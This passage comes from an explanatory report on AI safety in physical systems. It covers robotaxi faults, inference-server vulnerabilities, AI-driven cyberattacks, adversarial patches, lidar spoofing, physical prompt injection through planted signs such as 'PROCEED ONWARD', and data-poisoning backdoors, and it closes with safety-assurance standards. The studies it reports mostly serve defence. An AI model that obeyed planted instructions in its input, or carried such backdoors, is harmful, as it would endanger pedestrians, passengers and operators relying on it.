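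The early recalls suggest that manufacturers or hospitals found these problems soon after doctors began using the devices, and that better testing beforehand might have caught some of them. Many AI devices reach the American market without a clinical trial, because a manufacturer can often get authorization by showing that its product is similar to an existing one.

The recall counts don't separate failures caused by AI from other failures, because a "diagnostic or measurement error" could come from a fault in any part of the device. Like the bug counts from public code, they also leave out how much each device was used and how many people were harmed. Recalls probably understate the problem more in medicine than on the road, because a missed tumour, which the patient may only learn of months later or never, is much harder to notice than a car in a construction zone.

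### How bad is this, given the miles driven?

Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week by autumn 2025, according to NHTSA. The faulty school-bus release was in wide use for about nine weeks, so the fleet drove roughly 18 million miles with it. Twelve citations over that distance is one for every 1.5 million miles, more than a typical American drives in a century.

Miles are the wrong measure here because most miles involve no school bus. The useful comparison would be between the share of stopped school buses that Waymo cars passed illegally and the same share for human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before it decided on the recall, but the company included no such comparison in its report.

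Crashes are easier to compare. The most thorough published method is in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo. They counted the crashes involving Waymo's driverless cars, sorted them by severity and type, and divided by the miles driven. For the human rate, they used police records and mileage estimates from the same areas, counting only passenger vehicles on streets other than freeways. They adjusted this rate to reflect the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since a busy centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb. They also allowed for minor crashes that people never report to the police.

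On this measure, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. By autumn 2026 the company was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes, a figure that Rivers repeats without giving the method behind it.

Outside experts accept some of this and question the rest. Perez (2026), in *What experts say about LA’s autonomous cars and their safety record*, describes the record as improving, with caveats. Waymo's own staff chose the method, although the crash reports they used are public. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars with poor brakes, so a company can beat it without matching a sober driver in a new car. Waymo can also take its cars off flooded roads and closed freeways, while people often have to drive in whatever conditions they find. Deaths are rare, at a little over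 one per 100 million miles in the United States, and Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that robotaxis haven't driven far enough to show that they kill fewer people.

These objections weaken the result but don't overturn it. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance, 30 of them involving alcohol. If Waymo has 15 over the same distance, it still has 79% fewer than the 70 that didn't involve alcohol. Koopman's point about deaths is harder to answer, and only data from more driving can settle it. The study also excludes freeways, so it doesn't show whether Waymo is safe in the construction zones.

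A fleet can be much safer than human drivers on average and still have a dangerous fault in every car. The school-bus fault didn't raise Waymo's crash rate, because no car hit anyone. A crash can also add to the rate when the car has no fault. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. NHTSA, which opened an investigation, said the child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Better software might have slowed the car sooner near a school, or it may be that no driver could have stopped in time.

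Even if the school-bus fault did occasionally cause a crash, the fleet's average crash rate would barely change. Suppose a fleet drives two million miles a week and meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles, or 200 times a week. If the fault makes the cars pass one bus in ten, there are 20 violations a week. If a car hits a child in one violation in a thousand, that happens about once every 50 weeks, or every 100 million miles. Suppose also that over that distance human drivers would have 20 serious crashes and the fleet, without the fault, would have three. The fault adds a fourth, so the fleet has 80% fewer serious crashes than human drivers instead of 85% fewer. Its owner could still advertise an excellent record, although the average would not show the danger to children getting off school buses.

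The invented figures matter less than the fact that the situation is rare and the fault is in every car. Bad human drivers are scattered, and one person ignoring a stop arm doesn't make the next driver do the same, although five drivers in Austin ignored stop arms within a few minutes. Waymo's cars share their faults. Two of them hit the same towed pickup, and seven drove into closed lanes on a single day in May.

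Shared software also makes faults easier to repair. Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars for the school-bus fault in under two weeks, faster than any government could retrain 3,000 careless drivers. But the August release that contained the fault reached the fleet the same way, and most of the miles behind Waymo's safety record at that point were driven on older versions without it.

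## How do ordinary software flaws let attackers into AI systems?

The Waymo faults were accidents, but an attacker can look for similar faults, and most of the places to look are outside the model. A system's attack surface is every point where an attacker can send it input or alter it. For a driverless car or an automated plant, this includes the program that runs the model, the files the model comes in, libraries from other companies, the update channel, and any network the system shares with other equipment. Attackers can also fool the model itself with doctored scenes, text or training data, but they often don't need to.

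Attackers can also exploit a system's links to remote staff. Without changing a car's software, an intruder using a remote assistant's account could deliberately give it the kind of wrong answer that sent a Waymo car past a school bus in Austin.

### Data that can carry code

An inference server is a program that keeps a trained model loaded and answers requests from other programs. A hospital might use one to analyse scans for several departments. Large models need many processors working together, so the parts of a server constantly send data to each other. To send something complicated, such as a half-finished calculation, one part turns it into a string of bytes and another part rebuilds it, a step called deserialization.

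Python, the language that most AI developers use, has a convenient format called pickle for saving data. A pickle contains steps for rebuilding the data, and the receiving program carries them out without checking them first. Whoever creates the pickle can therefore add a step that gives an attacker access to the system.

Deserialization, which turns stored or transmitted data back into objects a program can use, is unsafe when the data comes from an untrusted sender and its format can include instructions. The sender can then run their own code on the receiving computer. Other formats, such as JSON, avoid this problem because they can hold text, numbers and lists but no instructions to run.

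### One mistake in six products

In 2024, the company Oligo Security found that Meta's Llama Stack, which runs language models, accepted pickles over a network connection without checking who had sent them. Meta switched to JSON that October. Oligo then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM, the Modular Max Server and Microsoft's research program Sarathi-Serve, and published all the findings in November 2025 (The Hacker News, 2025).

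The products had the same flaw because developers had copied code from each other, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with "Adapted from vLLM". vLLM and NVIDIA fixed their versions in May 2025, and Modular fixed its version in June. When Oligo Security published its account, Sarathi-Serve was still vulnerable and SGLang's fixes were incomplete.

Copied code is harder to repair than a shared library. If six products use the same library, its maintainers can fix it once and the six teams can install the new version. An update to the original doesn't reach a copied file. A carmaker that checks its third-party components against a list of known flaws may miss a flaw in copied code, because the copy isn't on its component list.

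Oligo's researchers also found thousands of connections of this type open to the public internet, some of which clearly belonged to working inference servers. They didn't establish how many an attacker could use. The company sells software that detects such attacks, which gives it a reason to sound alarmed, but several of the affected developers confirmed the problem by fixing it.

### Flaws in Triton and vLLM

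In August 2025, NVIDIA patched more than a dozen flaws in Triton, its inference server for many kinds of model, according to SecurityWeek. The security company Wiz had reported three of them and showed that an attacker could combine them. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how an attacker without a login could start with a minor information leak and end with complete control of the server. Because the leak is minor on its own, a team that ranked each flaw separately might have fixed it last.

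Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two more flaws, which let a remote attacker crash the server. Both scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Automated tools had flagged the suspicious code, but a person had to work out whether an attacker could exploit it.

vLLM has had repeated trouble with model files. A downloaded model may come with Python code as well as its trained numbers, and vLLM has a setting that is supposed to stop that code from running. According to OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, vLLM ran the code at startup even with the setting off. An attacker who could influence which model files the server loaded could therefore take over the computer before the server had answered a single request.

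The developers fixed this in version 0.14.0, but there were other ways around the setting. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2015* (2026) describes one in which just loading a model's configuration could run an attacker's code. NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes two files in which programmers had permanently switched the permission on, whatever the user chose. That flaw lasted until version 0.18.0. NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) describes another flaw that let a malicious model run code, which lasted until version 0.22.0.

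An operator who turned the code off and installed every update was therefore still vulnerable, at least with some models and settings. Checking the model's accuracy wouldn't have helped, because the model could give good answers while the code beside it did something else.

Attackers could exploit other vLLM flaws by sending requests to the server. GitLab's copy of one advisory describes how an attacker could take over a server that handled video, although the flaw did not affect servers without a video model. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* includes a flaw in code that fetches images and audio. The developers had added protections after three earlier advisories about the same kind of mistake, but had missed this code. As with the bug counts for driving software, a long list of advisories may partly reflect how many people are looking for flaws.

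### From a server to a machine

These flaws are in servers, many of which run in data centres far from any machinery. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Triton Vulnerabilities Could Let Attackers Hijack AI Inference Servers* quotes Wiz's researchers as saying that a successful attack could lead to stolen models, exposed data, altered model responses and a foothold deeper in the network. The last two matter most for physical safety.

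Suppose a chemical plant has an inference server that works out the best temperature for a reactor, and an attacker takes it over. The danger depends on what the server may do:

- If it only displays a recommendation, the attacker can show a bad one, and the operator may or may not notice.
- If it sends temperatures straight to the reactor's controller, the attacker can choose any temperature that the controller accepts. The controller's fixed limits still apply, and so does any separate device that shuts the reactor down when it gets too hot.
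- If it can log in to the controller and change its program, the attacker may be able to remove the limits as well.

Separating the networks can prevent the second and third cases. A one-way link sends plant data out to the server but physically can't carry a command back, which fits the advice from CISA and its partners to push data out of the control network. The first case is still possible because the bad recommendation reaches the reactor through the operator.

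The separation between office and plant networks tends to have gaps because engineers and suppliers want remote access to the plant and are given it. Monitum OT's *FBI warns attackers use autonomous AI against infrastructure and government* (2026), a security vendor's briefing for industrial sites, describes these remote-access paths as the point where an attack on the office could approach the plant. The vendor recommends allowing logins only from a few known computers and requiring a second proof of identity.

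A car's driving model usually runs on board, so an attacker can't reach it by breaking into a cloud server that answers questions. The machines that build the company's software are a better target. OSV's entry on the configuration flaw lists developers' machines and automated build jobs among the systems at risk. An intruder on one of these machines might alter a model before the company signs it as genuine. The altered model would then carry a valid signature, and the cars would install it.

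Attackers can also get in through suppliers. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November 2026 FBI alert about a breach that affected customers of ConnectWise Cloud Backup and led to attempted sign-ins at more than 2,250 customer accounts. Those were office systems, but a breach at a company that maintains plant controllers could spread in the same way.

### Attacks on physical equipment

An ordinary software flaw can let an attacker take over a car's steering. At Black Hat Asia in April 2025, the security company PCAutomotive presented an attack on a 2020 Nissan Leaf. Its researchers got in through the entertainment system's Bluetooth connection and could then turn the steering wheel, even while the car was moving. The car had a filter between its internal networks, but it let through messages it should have blocked.

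In September 2025, researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several walking robots from the Chinese company Unitree, including humanoids. The robots accepted Wi-Fi settings over Bluetooth, shared the same built-in encryption keys and didn't check the settings properly. An attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others nearby.

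There has also been at least one real attack on physical equipment. In April 2025, intruders opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, and water ran out for about four hours, though nobody was hurt. Reports traced the break-in to a weak password on a control panel accessible from the internet. Norway's security police later blamed pro-Russian hackers.

None of these attacks involved a trained model or an inference server. The Leaf and the robots show that a flaw in a minor feature can give attackers access to the motors, and the dam shows that people will use such access. The Triton and vLLM advisories show that attackers can take over the software that runs models. A complete attack, from a flawed inference server to a dangerous movement, is still inferred from these separate cases, but it is plausible wherever a server can send commands to a machine.

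### AI-assisted attacks in late 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use "agentic" frameworks, in which a language model plans and carries out a break-in step by step. Security testers originally built such tools to test systems with the owner's permission.

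The NCSC judged that none of the weaknesses were new. The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. The agency thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

That is more reassuring for an office than for an industrial plant. An office can replace an old laptop in an afternoon, but a plant's controller may stay in service for decades with publicly known weaknesses. Its owner may have relied on nobody bothering to look for it, which offers little protection when a tool can search all night for a few dollars.

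On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had targeted several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October. In its November alert, the FBI had listed energy, healthcare and manufacturing among the targets and noted that some intruders gained privileged access in under three hours. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what most people call "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order.

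The techniques in the December warning, such as guessing passwords and probing login pages, are mostly ways into office and cloud systems. The FBI describes attacks running from reconnaissance to data theft, but doesn't report any tampering with machinery. An attack on an energy company doesn't necessarily reach its turbines, although the office network may be the first step towards them.

KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute on a simulated company network with no planted flaws. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards switched off, broke through in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. The network had no security team to respond. It also represented an office, so the test doesn't show whether the model could take over an industrial plant.

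### Patch now or test first?

After that test, the NCSC told organizations to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. For a safety-critical function, this conflicts with the usual practice of re-examining every change. Engineers need to work out what the change affects, repeat the relevant tests and check that the argument for the system's safety still holds, which can take weeks. Waymo's August 2025 release is an example of an update that changed more than its developers realized.

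Security patches can be large changes. vLLM fixed its copy of the unsafe pickle code by making a new engine the default. A different engine might take longer to return an answer or round its numbers differently. Hardly anyone would notice this in a chatbot, but it could be dangerous in a machine. In the earlier example, a delay of 150 milliseconds was enough to cause the collision with the van.

The case for patching quickly is strongest when attackers are already exploiting a flaw. In April 2026, the developers of LMDeploy, another inference server, disclosed a flaw in its image-loading code that could give attackers access to internal networks. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) reports attacks within about 12 hours of the disclosure, and The Hacker News (2026) reports them within 13. A team that waited until the next morning to begin its safety tests would have done so after the attacks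 had started.

Most software flaws don't attract attackers quickly, if at all. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counts 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published. According to VulnCheck, about 23% of the 495 were under attack on or before the day they were published, down from 29% in 2025. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

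If both figures cover the same 495 flaws, about 116 were under attack by the day they were published, and roughly 250 had their first known attack more than 80 days later. For the roughly 130 in between, the speed of patching could decide whether the patch arrived before the first known attack. For the first 116, even a patch within hours of publication came too late to prevent the first attacks, although it could still protect everyone the attackers hadn't reached.

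These figures give a plant some reason to think it can often safely spend a few weeks on testing. But they cover all kinds of software, include only detected exploitation, and end in June, before the rise the NCSC reported. Rapid7, another security company, found that attackers exploited 146 newly disclosed serious flaws in 2025, up from 71 the year before.

The UK NCSC's May 2026 guidance recommends updating by default but makes exceptions for safety-critical systems, according to Security Affairs' *AI speeds flaw discovery, forcing rapid updates, UK NCSC warns*. An exempted system still has the flaw, so its owner needs some other protection while testing the update. The simplest is to disconnect the vulnerable part from the network. NCSC New Zealand recommends minimizing the internet exposure of industrial equipment in any case. A robotaxi company can also keep its cars parked for a few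 days, which is expensive but safe.

It's better to plan for urgent patches when designing the system. If the inference server can only suggest actions, and a small separate controller enforces the limits, the owner can patch the server the same day without changing the controller. If the server controls braking directly, every urgent patch also changes the braking system.

The emergency response to an attack also needs a safety check. The FBI recommends that organizations configure their systems to isolate affected machines automatically, because people react too slowly to an AI-driven attack. A false alarm in an office means some lost work, but in a hospital or a plant the isolated machine might be keeping somebody alive or a process stable. Engineers therefore have to find out beforehand what the machine does when it loses its connection.

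## Can an attacker fool the model itself?

An attacker who can't find a flaw in a car's software may still be able to fool the model by putting something misleading in front of the car's sensors. Attackers can also tamper with the training data so the model learns the wrong thing. Researchers have demonstrated both many times, often with cheap equipment. It is much less clear how often these attacks would work on a commercial vehicle in traffic.

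### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. If the model turns an input x into an output f(x), the attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ ε.

The bars stand for the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. In a photograph of a stop sign, d might shift each pixel by a shade or two. A person still sees a stop sign, but the model's answer changes.

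An attacker calculates how the model's output responds to each pixel, then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error. These small effects add up across an image that may have a million pixels, whereas random changes of the same size rarely do much.

An attacker at the roadside can't edit a car's camera image, so physical attacks usually limit the size of the altered area but not how much it changes. The attacker optimizes a conspicuous patch over many simulated views at once, so that it works from different angles and in different light, then prints it and sticks it on an object.

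The calculation requires access to the model, which a carmaker won't hand over. Attackers therefore design the patch on public models and hope it also fools the private one. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimized patches on two public object detectors and tried them on a third. The third detector scored about 57 out of 100 on a standard set of photographs when the objects had plain grey patches on them, and 32 when they had the adversarial patches. The researchers didn't test a commercial system.

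### Altered objects and signs

Reflected sunlight can also fool a model. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect the sun onto a 30 km/h sign, and a classifier read the sign as 80 km/h. Black-and-white stripes can make a vehicle misjudge the distance to an obstacle, according to *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (University of Florida, 2026). Stereo cameras calculate distance by matching points between two views, and it's easy to match the wrong stripe.

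Similar attacks work on robot arms. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes placing a printed patch in the workspace of a real arm controlled by a model that turned camera images and written instructions directly into movements. The patch reduced the success rate from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on another, with 50 trials per condition. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that specially designed objects also made robots fail, and that most of the effect carried over from simulation to a real two-armed robot. These experiments measured failed tasks rather than injuries, but an arm that misses its target could hit whatever is next to it.

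### False sensor signals

Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. If a pulse returns after time t, the object is ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. An attacker can insert false pulses or drown out the real ones.

An attacker may be able to fool a lidar with mirrors instead of a laser. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used about $60 worth of mirrors. A mirror that deflects the pulses away from a traffic cone can hide the cone. A mirror that deflects them onto another object creates a ghost of that object behind the mirror, because the lidar calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line. On a test vehicle running the full Autoware software, the mirrors caused false emergency braking. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) showed that false lidar signals can also make a moving robot miscalculate its own position.

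Earlier laser attacks had worked only at walking pace and from at most 15 metres away. For *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues built a device that finds a lidar by its infrared light, follows it with a motor and floods it with pulses. They set the device up beside a private road, 10 metres from a pedestrian, and drove a car towards both from about 110 metres away, making four runs at each of six speeds. At 60 km/h, the attack hid the pedestrian from the lidar's object detector at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away, which is roughly the braking distance at that speed, not counting reaction time.

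Automated driving software wasn't controlling that car, because the team had nowhere safe to test it. In a separate test at up to 5 km/h, Autoware drove a small vehicle towards an inflatable car. The vehicle normally stopped 7 metres short, but under attack it hit the inflatable car. Autoware's detector in this test used fixed rules to group nearby lidar points, so the attack doesn't depend on a weakness in a neural network.

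### Instructions in the scene

Some experimental robots and vehicles decide what to do next using a language model that can also interpret pictures. The model can read any text in view, and it doesn't reliably distinguish its operator's instructions from text that a stranger has placed in the scene. Planting instructions in a model's input is called prompt injection.

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) tested misleading signs on a robotic car. Another vehicle blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. Without a sign, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrongly chose to proceed about 4% of the time. This rose to 88% with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 93% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, an open model, the rate rose from 17% to 54% with the sign on the vehicle and 42% with the sign beside it. GPT-4o's written reasoning mentioned that the car might hit something if it moved forward,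 but cited a sign reading "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that moving was safe.

Whether a sign fools the model depends heavily on its wording and colours, which Burbano and colleagues chose with an automated search. In a drone-landing task with GPT-4o, signs with poorly chosen words in optimized colours worked 6% of the time, well-chosen words in plain colours 26%, and both together 73%. In simulated flights without a sign, a drone always landed on a clear roof. When the researchers put a "Safe to land" sign on a neighbouring roof covered in debris, the drone landed there in 92% of the runs.

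Models newer than GPT-4o can also be fooled. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) covers 12 models, including Gemini 3 Flash, and reports that planted text worked best when a model had to make a judgement or give directions. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports success rates above 80% on a ground vehicle with a camera, even though the attacker didn't know what the user had asked the model. But a sign can't cause a collision by fooling the model if separate software decides when to brake.

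### Poisoned data and backdoors

Data poisoning means tampering with the training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The most worrying result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) added pictures of stop signs with small stickers to a training set and labelled them as speed-limit signs. The trained model handled ordinary signs about as well as before, but it misclassified more than 90% of the stop signs with stickers as speed-limit signs.

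An accuracy test won't reveal a backdoor unless the test data contains the trigger. The attacker may not need to poison much data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Their backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, but a backdoor in a robot could trigger a movement. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, reports on research at Binghamton University into robots that attack the people they serve.

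Poisoning a model requires more access than using a printed sign, but the attacker gains more from it. A single backdoor would be in every car of a fleet, and an accomplice could trigger it with a sticker.

### From a wrong detection to a collision

A car can misread one camera frame without doing anything dangerous. *SoK*, a 2025 review by Zhang, Luo and colleagues, traced the attacks in 121 papers through the rest of the vehicle to find which could end in a collision.

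Suppose a patch hides a parked van from the camera. The lidar may still detect the van, and the fusion software, which combines data from the sensors, may keep it. If the fusion software drops the van, the tracker, which follows each object over time, can fill in a few missed frames. The attacker therefore has to hide the van for many frames in a row while the car moves and its view of the patch changes. A missed stop sign may not matter if the car has a map that includes the sign.

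To cause hard braking, a false object, or ghost, normally has to appear close to the car, where real objects return so many lidar points that they are hard to fake. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that instead creates a moving ghost further away and maintains it for several frames. The tracker classes it as a vehicle, the prediction software calculates that it will cut in, and the planner brakes.

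Details of the software can determine whether an attack works. In one published experiment, objects placed around a parked car made a prediction model forecast that the car would move. The open-source system Apollo doesn't predict paths for objects that are moving too slowly, so the false path would never reach its planner.

Later stages can also make a small error worse. Using recorded driving data, Zhang and colleagues switched the label on a nearby vehicle from "car" to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker discarded the car's history and started again, leaving the software with no prediction of where the car was going. In 2018, with no attacker involved, Uber's software lost track of Elaine Herzberg in much the same way.

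A system that combines sensors also needs a rule for when they disagree. If a car brakes whenever either the camera or the lidar detects an obstacle, an attacker can make it brake unnecessarily by fooling one of them. If it brakes only when both detect one, fooling either is enough to hide an obstacle. Real systems weigh the sensors in more complicated ways, but their designers still have to trade missed obstacles against false alarms.

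### Would this work on a real car?

The best evidence for doubt comes from *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), another NDSS 2025 study. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent car models from popular brands and tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from them. They used three published attacks, each designed on two public models, which gave 30 combinations of attack, sign and car. They ran each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. The attack worked every time in two combinations and never in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

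Wang and colleagues think that memory is one reason. Three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it had disappeared, and dropped it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed every time the car could recognize it. Suppose the car has 20 independent chances and a patch works 90% of the time. The probability that the patch hides the sign all 20 times is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A fake sign has to succeed only once. If it fools the car just 10% of the time, the probability that it works at least once is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice, successive views are similar, so the gap is smaller.

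Memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car model without it resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a model that had it. The researchers also didn't adapt the attacks to the cars. A determined attacker could buy the same car and keep changing the patch until it worked. The results show that these attacks don't transfer well to commercial cars, but they don't show that the cars are robust. Driver-assistance cameras may also differ a lot from a robotaxi's sensors.

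Sensor fusion is a better reason for doubt, but the evidence is thin. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on detection or positioning against a system that combined sensors. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies and found the same bias towards single sensors, along with little testing in real conditions. They argue that fusion gives attackers a new target. Published examples include a 3D-printed object that fools camera and lidar together, and false lidar points arranged to match the camera image. Khan and colleagues also created phantom objects by combining an infrared laser with lidar spoofing, though only in simulation.

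Attackers can also time an attack or adjust it as the car responds. One attack in Zhang and colleagues' review sends false satellite-navigation signals only when the car's other position estimates are unreliable, which is enough to push it off the road. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the target car, with a camera to track the target's response. If the target didn't turn sharply enough, the screen showed a stronger pattern. In simulation, this led the target to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes, and the team also tried it on a small physical car. The target steered mainly by camera, so a car that relies on lidar and detailed maps would probably be harder to misdirect.

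The sceptics are right that a high success rate on a research model is weak evidence that an attack would work on a commercial car. But an attacker needs only one attack that works, so the average success rate of many attacks is a poor measure of the danger. A patch that hid stop signs from one popular car model every time would be a serious problem even if it failed on all other cars.

There seems to be no confirmed case of an adversarial patch, a spoofed lidar signal or a planted instruction injuring anyone outside research. People do interfere with sensors and driverless cars, though. False satellite-navigation signals are common near war zones, where they give ships and aircraft wrong positions. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. For someone who only wants to cause a crash, throwing a rock is far easier than aiming a laser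 at a moving lidar. But the laser's light is invisible, so the crash might look like an ordinary malfunction.

### Defences

Adversarial training adds attacked examples, with the correct answers, to the training data. This makes a model harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary inputs. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues trained a network this way on small photographs. It classified about 87% of ordinary pictures and 46% of attacked ones correctly. A network trained without attacked examples does better on ordinary pictures but gets almost all attacked ones wrong. The protection also applies mainly to the kinds of change used in training. Some methods can prove that no change below a given size will alter the answer, but a large sticker or a mirror exceeds that size.

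Input filters try to clean up or block suspicious input before it reaches the model. *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) tested three defences for robot arms: a warning in the model's instructions, a second check of its answer, and masking any text in the image. All three substantially reduced the success of 20 attack prompts on three leading models. But masking text is risky on a road, because a car has to read temporary signs at roadworks. Waymo's cars have already driven into closed lanes even without an attack. Burbano and colleagues argue that the model should instead judge whether an instruction is appropriate in context. This is sensible but much harder to build.

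Consistency checks compare sensors with each other, or compare each new measurement with the last few. These checks work best against crude attacks. For example, Sato and colleagues note that flooding a lidar leaves a distinctive random pattern of points, which software should be able to detect.

Attackers can get past most of these defences if they know about them and design their attacks accordingly. If a filter removes sharp patterns, the attacker can search for smooth ones. A defence that stops existing attacks may therefore look much stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar tricks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

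Lidar makers have the same problem. Some newer lidars send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject echoes with the wrong gap. Against two such lidars, the basic flooding attack removed at most about 20% of the points in the target area. Sato and colleagues then fired their laser only while the lidar was scanning that area, which let it fire much faster without overheating, and removed at least 96% of the points. On the road at 60 km/h, this version reliably hid the pedestrian until the car was 40 metres away. At closer range, the result is hard to interpret because the detector missed the pedestrian about half the time even without an attack. A more complicated pulse code would be harder to defeat, but it needs more laser power, which could harm people's eyes.

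A car can respond sensibly to an attack without identifying it correctly. Sato and colleagues suggest slowing down when the lidar data looks wrong, as human drivers should when they can't see. An attacker can still make the car stop. That is much less dangerous than hiding a pedestrian from it, though a stopped car on a freeway is also dangerous. An independent fallback system can help only if the same attack doesn't also fool its sensors.

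## How is conventional safety-critical software assured, and where does machine learning break the method?

None of the defences against attack is reliable by itself, and most of the accidents described earlier involved no attacker. Developers therefore need a general method for becoming confident that the software controlling a brake or a valve is safe enough. Engineers have long had such a method for conventional code, and it works well in airliners, which depend heavily on software but very rarely crash because of a programming mistake. However, several of its steps assume that a person designed the software's behaviour and wrote it down.

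### From hazards to tested code

For a function that brakes a car automatically, for example, engineers begin with hazard analysis, listing the dangerous states that the function could cause or fail to prevent. The car might keep heading for an obstacle, or brake hard on a clear freeway with a truck close behind. For each hazard, they judge how badly people could get hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could still avoid the accident. These judgements determine the integrity level.

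The engineers then write requirements, such as "brake if the camera or the lidar reports an obstacle in the car's path and the car is moving". Designers split each requirement into smaller ones for individual pieces of software, and programmers write code to meet them. The team records which code meets which requirement, which is known as traceability. They use this record to find missing features and to find code that no requirement calls for, which they must justify or delete.

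Independent reviewers check the requirements, the design and the code. Testers write tests based on the requirements, because tests based on the code would mostly confirm what the code already does. Finally, the team measures coverage, or how much of the code those tests ran. If some code never ran, a test or a requirement may be missing, or the code may not belong there.

Four standards apply versions of this method in different industries:

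| Standard | Used for | Integrity levels, loosest to strictest |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment, and the model for several other standards | SIL 1 to SIL 4 |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | ASIL A to ASIL D |
| DO-178C | Aircraft software | Level E to level A |
| IEC 62304 | Medical device software | Class A to class C |

The letters can confuse people who move between industries, because A is the strictest level in aviation and the least strict in cars. In all four standards, stricter levels require more work. DO-178C, for example, has 71 objectives for level A software and 26 for level D.

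The standards regulate how people develop software because engineers can't look up how often an undiscovered mistake will cause a failure. They can estimate how often a valve will stick from how often similar valves have stuck, but software doesn't wear out. The ISO/IEC technical report *Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) calls a failure "systematic" if it has a definite cause that only a change to the design, the process or something similar can remove.

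The method can still fail if its first step, the hazard analysis, is done poorly, because good code and thorough tests can't make up for it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to a faulty sensor. The software did what Boeing had specified. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) note in *Unsafe at any AUC* that Boeing had pointed regulators to the system's good record in a military tanker, although the airliner's version had important differences that pilots didn't know about.

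### A coverage example

The braking requirement above has the form "(A or B) and C". A means the camera reports an obstacle, B means the lidar reports one, and C means the car is moving. Each is either true (T) or false (F).

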